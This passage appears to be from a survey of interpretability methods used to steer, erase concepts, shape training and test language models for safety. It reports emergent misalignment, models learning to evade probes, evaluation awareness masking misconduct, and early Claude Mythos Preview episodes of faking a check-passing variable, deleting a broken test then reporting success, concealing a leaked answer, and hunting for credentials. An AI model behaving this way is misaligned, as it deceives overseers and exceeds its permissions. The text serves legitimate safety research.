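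Autoregressive image models need a different map. Many recent ones don't write a picture pixel by pixel. They predict a whole grid of tokens at once, starting with a coarse version and adding finer ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, measured how much information flows from a concept's words to each combination of layer, scale and position in the grid, and averaged this over many prompts. At the top 5 per cent of these places, they either replaced the prompt with a neutral one during generation ("a person" for "The Batman") or fine-tuned the model. The results for Infinity-8B, with the FID for ordinary prompts after nudity removal, were:

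| Method | Nudity detections | Violence detections | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 211 | 1,282 | 29.3 |
| Neutral prompt at located places | 55 | 251 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning at located places | 75 | 306 | 29.9 |
| S-VARE | 82 | 384 | 30.1 |
| CAT | 25 | 300 | 170.7 |

CAT had the fewest nudity detections largely because it damaged the model so badly that it produced generic pictures whatever the prompt. The neutral-prompt method raised FID from 29.3 to 52.4, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' description of it as leaving unrelated content fully intact. Fine-tuning at the located places gave the better result, as it was slightly more effective than S-VARE with almost no loss of quality, and localisation cut training time by 83 per cent.

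### When text and pictures share weights

UCE and ESD-x depend on matrices that process only text. *EraseAnything++* (2026) notes that Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, because text and image tokens attend to each other jointly. But the text tokens in Flux's dual-stream blocks still have their own weights, which an engineer can change.

Single-stream transformers such as Z-Image remove even that separation by putting text and image tokens into one sequence and multiplying all of them by the same query, key and value matrices. Because the matrices are shared, training that weakens the response to a word also changes how the network processes the picture. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the usual fine-tuning methods turned such a model's output into noise.

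Their solution is to apply the trained change Δ only to text tokens:

text token: (W + Δ)h

image token: Wh

Older erasure methods then run without destroying the model, but some fail to remove the concept and others produce severe artefacts. Z-Erase also limits side effects. When a training step would help erasure but harm other concepts, the algorithm shifts the step towards preserving them until the expected harm is within a set tolerance. Blocking attention to the concept's word also removes the concept, but fails when the wording changes slightly.

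In Flux, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped parts of the joint attention between a cat prompt and a dog prompt. Swapping the keys changed little, but swapping the values turned one animal into the other, so the values carry most of the content. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) edits Z-Image by training only the layer that prepares the text before it joins the image tokens, but its only evidence is example pictures. BLOCK intervenes at a similar point. All of these methods intervene where the text is still separate from the picture.

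### Removed or only disconnected?

An edit that acts only on text changes how the network responds to a painter's name, but not its ability to paint in that style. For example, HiRM's edited text encoder also suppresses concepts in Flux without further training. Flux's image network is unchanged, so it retains whatever it had learned about drawing those concepts.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which erasure could work. Avoidance redirects the generator when the prompt names the concept, and the underlying knowledge may stay intact. Destruction makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the generator arrives at them. They compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles:

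| Method | Erased concept still recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seem to remove the concepts, which the unedited model draws recognisably about 78 per cent of the time. But erased concepts can often be recovered, and the methods that best resisted recovery generally did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, for example, directly lowers the probability of pictures of the concept, which removes it thoroughly but does a lot of damage to unrelated concepts.

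What the edited generator draws in place of the concept is also some evidence of whether the edit destroyed the concept or cut the prompt's guidance towards it, which Lu and colleagues call avoidance. As they strengthened the edit, gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one substitute, while both versions of ESD gave varied pictures. This fits the distinction, because a generator still guided towards a destroyed region should end up at the nearest likely picture, while one without that guidance could end up anywhere. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this test can't establish how any single method works.

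Disconnection may be enough for the shop, whose customers can only type prompts into its website, but it is much weaker protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What carries over to language models?

The mathematics carries over well between image generators and language models, as the similarity between UCE and MEMIT shows. Guidance also works for text. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to a language model that generates text by denoising, replacing the noise estimate with an estimate of the clean text.

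Ordinary language models do not have a separate pathway for text, as some image generators do. They use the same weights to read a prompt and write the reply, so an engineer cannot cut off a word's meaning at one narrow layer and leave the writing untouched. Single-stream image models are closer to language models in this respect, which is why the older methods failed on them. The nearest thing to disconnecting a concept in a language model is refusal, where the model recognises a request and declines it but keeps the knowledge.

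Erasing a concept from an image generator is easier than editing a fact in a language model. Any plausible picture without a painter's style counts as a success, whereas an edited language model has to give one particular new answer and draw the right conclusions from it. High removal rates for pictures are therefore not evidence that similar methods would remove hazardous knowledge from a language model. A user can also ask for such knowledge in pieces, without naming the whole.

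## Can knowledge of a model's internals shape what it learns in training?

Steering, editing and erasure mostly change a model after training. An engineer can also use directions and features earlier, to influence what the model learns. Suppose the shop's engineer fine-tunes the chatbot on old staff replies, some of which flattered customers or contained invented answers. She wants the model to learn about the products without learning those habits. She could look for suspicious replies before training, or intervene in the model's activations during training.

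### When a narrow lesson spreads

Much of this research studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data in one narrow area learns to behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappears if the training data presents the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself.

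At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained copies of the model on wrong advice in a single field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. They compared activations before and after this training, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when used for steering. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm.

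Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training data, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training replies more likely. Strengthening the character also strengthens its other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35 per cent of their answers misaligned. Steering an aligned Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, more than any fine-tuning run did. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers picked as promising caused misalignment, and how much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict whether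 it would. An engineer who compares activations before and after training therefore still has to use steering to test which changes matter.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Internal features are more useful for noticing the problem than for reversing it. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice data, or three quarters of the code data, was bad. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, and an engineer looking for an unfamiliar problem wouldn't.

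### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a typical way to build one, as a difference of averages between replies that fit the persona and replies that don't, all to the same neutral prompts. With the resulting vector v, an engineer can measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model towards the trait:

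shift = (average h after training − average h before) · v / ‖v‖

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed. They also found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more "evil", which would be hard to predict from reading the data. They proposed projecting training data onto persona vectors before fine-tuning to flag datasets likely to cause such changes.

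A screen of this kind may raise false alarms. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment. The top-ranked documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but it did when a language model had first turned the material into questions and answers.

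Persona vectors can also change what a model learns in training. In preventative steering, the engineer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose the model's activations measure 1 along the flattery direction, and the flattering replies in the training data become likely at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations reach 3. If the engineer adds 2 during training, the activations start at 3, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights to get them there. When she removes the vector, the activations return to 1.

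If she subtracted 2 during training instead, the weights would have to add 4 to reach the same point, and the finished model would be at 5. Real training won't compensate this exactly, but something similar seems to happen. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per condition.

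In a later post, *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi applied the method to learning new facts. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each worded in 20 ways. Such training can encourage hallucination, because a new true fact resembles an invented one to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent. They then compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level. When they subtracted the hallucination vector from the finished model as it ran, accuracy fell to 37 per cent and general knowledge was damaged. Adding the vector during training left accuracy at 79 per cent and scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, largely unchanged. Preventative steering also had almost no effect on MMLU when the model was trained on clean medical data.

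General knowledge is a poor guide to safety, though, as earlier tests of steering found. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. They measured how often each model fulfilled harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench. The arrows run from no steering to the strongest steering, and the trait scores, out of 100, are for the strongest steering:

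| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, hallucination data | Hallucination score | Harmful requests fulfilled, sycophancy data | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 95 | 8% → 12% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 77 | 20% → 14% | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 70 | 48% → 48% | 76 |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so they did not reflect the large changes in refusal. Most of those changes were improvements, but Tang and colleagues note that the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, so steering may mainly have prevented that damage. For sycophancy, scores on different safety tests moved in opposite directions on every model.

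The traits remained strong in most cases, whereas suppression was complete in the experiment on new facts. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. The training data also differed, and each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run. Another follow-up, *VSPO* (2026), uses steering vectors to vary a model's replies during reinforcement learning, so that training can make the steered behaviour permanent.

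### Removing directions while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during training instead of adding them. It projects them out of each activation, as directional ablation does in a finished model. The loss then no longer depends on the removed part of the activation, so its derivative along those directions is zero. Strengthening them at that layer doesn't lower the loss, so training has to fit the data in some other way.

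Nadaf tested the same operation on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the directions, Nadaf ran the original model on identical replies after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. The differences in activations were similar for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice with these directions removed, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

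The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf measured this score and broad misalignment on the same scale, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model lost only its bad character or also the ability to portray one. An engineer whose data mixes useful facts with bad habits would need to know this.

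Timing and method both mattered. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model while it ran eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Preventing weight updates from writing along the directions during training had no effect on misalignment (26.6 per cent, against 26.7 without the restriction), presumably because other weight changes could still activate them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the activations alone and add a penalty to the training loss. They chose 20 SAE features that could both cause and reduce misalignment when used for steering. For a feature that rises with misalignment, with strength f in the model being trained and f₀ in a frozen copy of the original, the penalty is

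ReLU(f − f₀)²

The penalty is zero unless training makes the feature stronger than it was. For features that weaken as misalignment increases, the penalty swaps f and f₀. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the total penalty relative to the ordinary training loss.

After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on wrong financial advice, 40 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent. Averaged over six subjects, a more moderate penalty cut misalignment by 93 per cent, added 2.7 percentage points of incoherent answers and reduced performance on the narrow task by 4 per cent. The penalty worked for all six subjects with the same 20 features, although the researchers had found them using only financial advice. At similar levels of task performance, it prevented more misalignment than preventative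 steering did.

Changing the training data may be simpler. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in as little as 5 per cent of carefully selected safety examples reduced broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't include this method in their comparison.

### Can a model keep the behaviour and lose the signal?

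The main objection to using internal signals in training is that the model may learn to evade them. If developers reward a model for low readings on a lie detector, it could learn to lie less or to lie in ways the detector misses. In the second case, the detector would no longer work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this danger in 2025 under the title "The most forbidden technique".

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) produced exactly this failure and then avoided it. The experiments started from models that comply with harmful requests and trained them with a probe score z(h), which is positive when the probe detects harmful text. The training loss was the average over the reply's tokens of

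max(0, 1 + z(h))

plus a term that limited other changes. With a fixed probe, the probe loss fell to zero while the model's replies stayed harmful, with scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had simply moved to the other side of the probe's boundary. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially.

Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of ability. After training, newly fitted probes distinguished honest from dishonest text almost as well as before, scoring 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the model hadn't lost the distinction. But the probes were tested on labelled examples that the researchers supplied, so the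 result doesn't show whether a probe would detect the lies the trained model still tells.

The loss also doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. After training against harmfulness, one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of responses, and many replies were garbled. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

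An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), found that the original probes remained more useful when the model learned from preferences between replies than when it learned from example replies. Training new probes restored high accuracy after either method.

Neel Nanda, who worked on CAFT, defends this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (February 2026). He expects training with model internals to be most effective when it influences how a model generalises. For example, a model trained on insecure code can learn just to write insecure code, or it can learn to be malicious. An intervention that makes malice harder to learn can work even if the model could get around it, because learning just to write insecure code is an easier way to fit the data. Nanda says that CAFT "seems to somewhat work". Neither CAFT nor preventative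 steering rewards the model when a detector finds nothing, so they give it less reason to evade detection than a probe loss does.

BLOCK-EM is a difficult case for this argument. The model could have learned a narrow lesson, but misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data. This happened even when they froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring. When they repeated their search, they found other features in the same layer that could now cause misalignment, and penalising those as well kept it lower. This is the kind of evasion the objection predicts, since BLOCK-EM penalises a reading of the model's internals, although a fresh search could still find the new features.

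Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining, because this puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe. The experiment with updated probes found no such effect, but it used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and its report leaves open whether stronger optimisation would produce one. Until someone tests that, developers who train against one internal detector should keep detectors of other kinds out of training.

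Nanda also expected that frontier developers wouldn't use model internals in training soon, because changing their training systems would be too much trouble. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days at most. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire plans to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that frontier developers already use a related method, inoculation prompting, in deployed systems. This method changes only the data, adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally. Like preventative steering, it supplies the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

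### A model built from named concepts

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, has released a language model that it trained from the start to use named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to predict those labels as well as the text. Just before the final matrix, the model writes its activation as a sum of concept vectors eᵢ with strengths cᵢ, plus a remainder r for everything the named concepts don't cover. If w is the final matrix's vector for a word, the word's score is

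score = c₁(e₁ · w) + c₂(e₂ · w) + … + r · w

An SAE also writes an activation as a sum of features, but it approximates a model that never used those features. Here the model itself computes with the sum, so setting the strength of "tenant–landlord law" to zero changes each word's score by a known amount. This is guaranteed only for a single prediction, and the remainder may still contain information about landlords.

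The loss of ability seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller training runs, this loss didn't grow with scale.

The company's evidence on steering is limited. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered a model toward each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts. A judge model's average score for the presence of the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen presents the harmonic mean of the two scores after steering, 0.997, as confirmation that both remain high, but quality scores go well above 1, so 0.997 is far from perfect. Nguyen also did not compare steering with asking for the concept in the prompt.

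An outside test had much worse results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised emergencies. Among 132 emergencies written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of emergency. The best setting corrected 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the correct answers. This setting turned the emergency concepts off, which should have made the model less likely to recognise danger. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 misses and spoiled 29 correct answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Ordinary activation steering of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, corrected 24 per cent of its misses and spoiled only 6 per cent of its correct answers.

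The test was hard for Steerling-8B, which Nguyen had described a month earlier as a base model without training to follow instructions. Across all 400 cases, the unsteered model flagged 35 per cent of the emergencies and 30 per cent of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Steering can't easily correct a distinction that is missing from the model's output. A fairer test would use a task that the unsteered model does well and compare changing its concepts with changing the prompt.

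## How are steering and internal readings used to test models for safety?

Safety testers can't wait for a real customer to give a chatbot the chance to commit fraud, so they create situations in which it could misbehave. In a honeypot test, the model might receive company emails, access to some files and an opportunity to delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act in a real company.

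Suppose a model deletes evidence in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, testers will see deletions in only 2 per cent of cases, a fifth of the rate expected in real use. They could exclude cases of verbalised evaluation awareness, in which the model mentions the test in its reasoning or reply, but this would miss unverbalised awareness, which shows up only in the model's activations.

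Developers can make the tests more realistic, or they can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. To suppress it, they find a direction v that seems to represent being tested, subtract a multiple of it, αv, from the activations while the model runs, and repeat the test. If misconduct becomes more common, recognising the test may have been preventing it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from that September, describes an experiment that began by looking for what training had changed inside the model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. For the honeypot tests, the researchers read the features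 only on the prompts, so the activity couldn't simply reflect the model's remarks about being tested. On ordinary documents, the features' activity hardly changed.

They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, by computing each word's score as

score = new + α (new − old)

This uses the same arithmetic as guidance in image generators, but with two models instead of two prompts. At α = 1, the exaggerated model's outputs identified the honeypots as tests more often and sooner. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's output hadn't mentioned a test, but the exaggerated model's output described the scenario as designed to pressure it.

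For the steering itself, the researchers used 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of sentences, such as one that describes the assistant as undergoing testing and one that describes it as having a conversation. Suppressing them had these effects:

| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
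|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8 to 9 per cent sometimes given as the result for the honeypots is the maximum across all 14 directions. Most directions gave 0 to 5 per cent, and 1 per cent is a single reply. All 14 made the model mention tests less often, so reducing those mentions wasn't enough to make it misbehave.

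Still, the unsteered model's rate of zero bad actions is weaker evidence than it looks. The model labelled more than 80 of the 100 honeypots as tests, which leaves fewer than 20 that it may have taken for real. A model that misbehaved 14 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no bad actions across 20 prompts.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less often, reacted more strongly to steering. Suppressing some directions made it misbehave more than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training probably came from evaluation awareness and some was independent of it. That seems fair, since the same steering affected the final version less.

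The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which an AI auditor sets up a scenario and interacts with the model over many turns. In one scenario, the model ran mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and had access to evidence that toxic runoff reached villages downstream. Without steering, it said the scenario looked like a test and declined to play the role. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept putting production first, even after reading that 47 people had arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning.

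In another audit, the steered model trained a system on private data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that this violated the policy. Suppressing the feature had evidently not removed the model's knowledge of the policy. Across the audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but it didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### Which kinds of misconduct increase?

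Later models show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) both report audits in which researchers suppressed evaluation awareness. They steered at every layer, with a strength equal to one tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer. For Mythos Preview, they used an early version of the model and three directions, which represented being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed.

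| Behaviour in audits | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user with misuse | among the largest increases | largest increase |
| Following harmful system prompts | among the largest increases | smaller increase |
| Deceiving users unprompted | smaller increase | small increase, no transcript above 4 out of 10 |
| Self-preservation and power-seeking | smaller increase | limited effect |

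The steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6. Of the four directions, only the one that contrasts testing with conversation had much effect on Opus 4.6. In separate tests, blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed, even where the model mentioned tests much less. Scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive a user didn't change either.

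They also used steering to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. If Opus 4.6 had been hiding its knowledge of biology because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its score. Steering with directions for evaluation awareness or refusal didn't change its scores on two sets of laboratory questions. This is mild evidence against sandbagging and also suggests that steering at this strength didn't broadly damage the model's abilities.

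The increase in misuse has two plausible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help real wrongdoers more often than unsteered tests suggest, because their requests don't look like tests. Or, as Anthropic points out, the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In that case, the steering would have disabled a safeguard that also works against real wrongdoers in ordinary use. Researchers would have to read the model's activations during real attempts at misuse to tell which explanation is right.

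### Reading activations in words

It is easy to count how often a model mentions tests in its text. To detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to take the activation at one token as input and write a short summary of what it represents. The verbaliser can catch concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a list of features.

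A natural language autoencoder adds a second network that has to reconstruct the activation from the summary alone:

h → text → ĥ

Training rewards summaries that keep the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, where h is the original activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same error, but it encodes the activation as a list of feature strengths instead of a passage of English. People don't have to label the activations.

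A small reconstruction error shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the text is true. A summary could have the right topic but a made-up name, and the reconstruction error might barely increase. Anthropic warns that its verbaliser can make up details of the context. The researchers trust a concept more when it appears repeatedly, especially at several token positions.

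Researchers applied the verbaliser just before each of the model's replies in the audits of Mythos Preview, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. A grader found no sign that the model was aware of being evaluated in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness in 7.6 per cent, most of it unverbalised. Counting by conversation instead of by turn gives a much higher figure, with 28.7 per cent of conversations containing some unverbalised awareness.

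In one of these conversations, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a darknet market, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. Both the stated reason and the verbaliser's description could be accurate, since a model can recognise a test and still have a sound reason to refuse.

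As a control, the researchers ran the verbaliser on 465 real coding sessions within Anthropic. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent) showed signs that the model suspected a test, so the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But the audits involved shutdowns, secrets and emergencies, while the real sessions were about programming. This difference in subject matter may explain some of the gap in suspicion between the two, and Anthropic accepts that models could wrongly suspect a test more often in serious real situations.

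A second tool was a probe built from the difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe the same situation without announcing one. It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The scenarios with the most unspoken awareness of being tested, such as those about shutting the model down, did not have obviously different alignment scores. So the 7.6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often this awareness occurs, and it doesn't measure how often awareness changes the model's behaviour.

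### Finding misconduct that the text conceals

Internal readings can also point testers to episodes they would otherwise miss. While Mythos Preview was in training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged those in which the activity of SAE features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking was in the top 1 per cent compared with a reference set. Software grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was just reading or writing about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. The researchers sometimes fixed the training problems they found, but they never used the features as a training signal, which would have risked teaching the model to evade them.

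In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. The variable had no function in the program. The model's text didn't mention a grader, but the verbaliser's output described the variable as a trick to mislead automated checks.

In another episode, the model deleted a test file after its own change broke the test, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser described thoughts about a grader at about 10 per cent of the tokens. SAE features for knowingly breaking a rule were active, but none for graders were. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. The researchers didn't test whether these apparent thoughts about graders affected what the model did.

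The readings were most informative when combined with the model's reasoning. In a third case, an early version accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database. It submitted the leaked number and chose a confidence interval that it described as "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests an honest mistake. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active only later, as it chose the interval. The text alone would have been enough to cause concern, but the readings showed more clearly when the accident turned into concealment.

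### Calm models and destructive actions

Some directions have effects that you wouldn't expect from their labels. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic took real coding transcripts from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, cut them off just before the action and had the model continue them many times. The researchers added directions for character traits and emotions. They had derived the emotion directions from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel those emotions.

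Steering with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration, paranoia, and perfectionist, cautious or analytical characters had the opposite effect. Making a model calmer therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer. The researchers suggest that positive directions push the model to act at once, whereas negative ones make it deliberate first, which tends to bring up the risks.

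The unsteered transcripts fit this account. In the turns before a destructive action, positive emotion directions were more active and negative and careful ones were less active than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. This matters because steering alone can't show that a direction plays the same role in an unsteered model.

A feature for unsafe and risky code was harder to interpret. In one episode where it was active, a user wanted a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and searched the computer's memory for them. Suppressing the feature made the model stop searching and continue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model declared the task unsafe and refused.

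With other transcripts, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a little amplification encourages the action and a lot leads to refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, which fits this explanation, but even the closest three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

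A tester who tries only one steering strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Strong amplification alone might make the feature look like a safeguard, while suppression alone might make it look like a cause of misconduct. Testers would see both roles if they ran several strengths in both directions and read the replies as well as counting bad actions.

### True behaviour or a third behaviour?

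A model with its evaluation awareness suppressed might behave as it does in real use. It might also behave in a third way, found neither in tests nor in real use, because the intervention has put its activations into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose that a test changes the activation from what it would be in the same situation in real life by some amount β of the test direction, plus other differences e:

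h_test = h_real + βv + e

Subtracting αv gives

h_real + (β − α)v + e

This equals h_real only if α matches β and e is zero. If α is too large, steering moves the model further from "this is a test" than any real situation would. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the researchers set α to roughly the highest value that kept strange outputs negligible, so it may not match β. A better choice would be the value at which the average reading along v equals the average in real use.

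Hua and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which the right answer was known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, they trained a model to show a harmless difference in behaviour during tests, which was to write type hints in Python code. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a function expects. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings.

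Hua and colleagues trained a model that wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment. When they steered it against evaluation awareness, it wrote code as if deployed, even with a cue that it was being tested. They had built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector couldn't simply have captured the new habit. This is the best evidence that such steering can recover deployment behaviour.

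It is less clear whether the result carries over to a model whose habits were not deliberately trained in. Anthropic used test and deployment prompts from Hua and colleagues for two of its four Opus 4.6 directions, and neither direction had much effect in the audits. Opus 4.6 may have had little hidden behaviour to reveal, or these directions may have missed whatever it uses to recognise a test. The effects of individual features also changed often during the training of Mythos Preview, so a vector from an early version may not have the same effect on a later one.

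The researchers' other controls rule out some alternatives:

- *Random directions.* For Sonnet 4.5, ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features, caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This makes it unlikely that any strong push would have done so. The four directions from sentence pairs had other lengths, so the control is weaker for them. Equal length also doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, as Luo and colleagues' tests showed.
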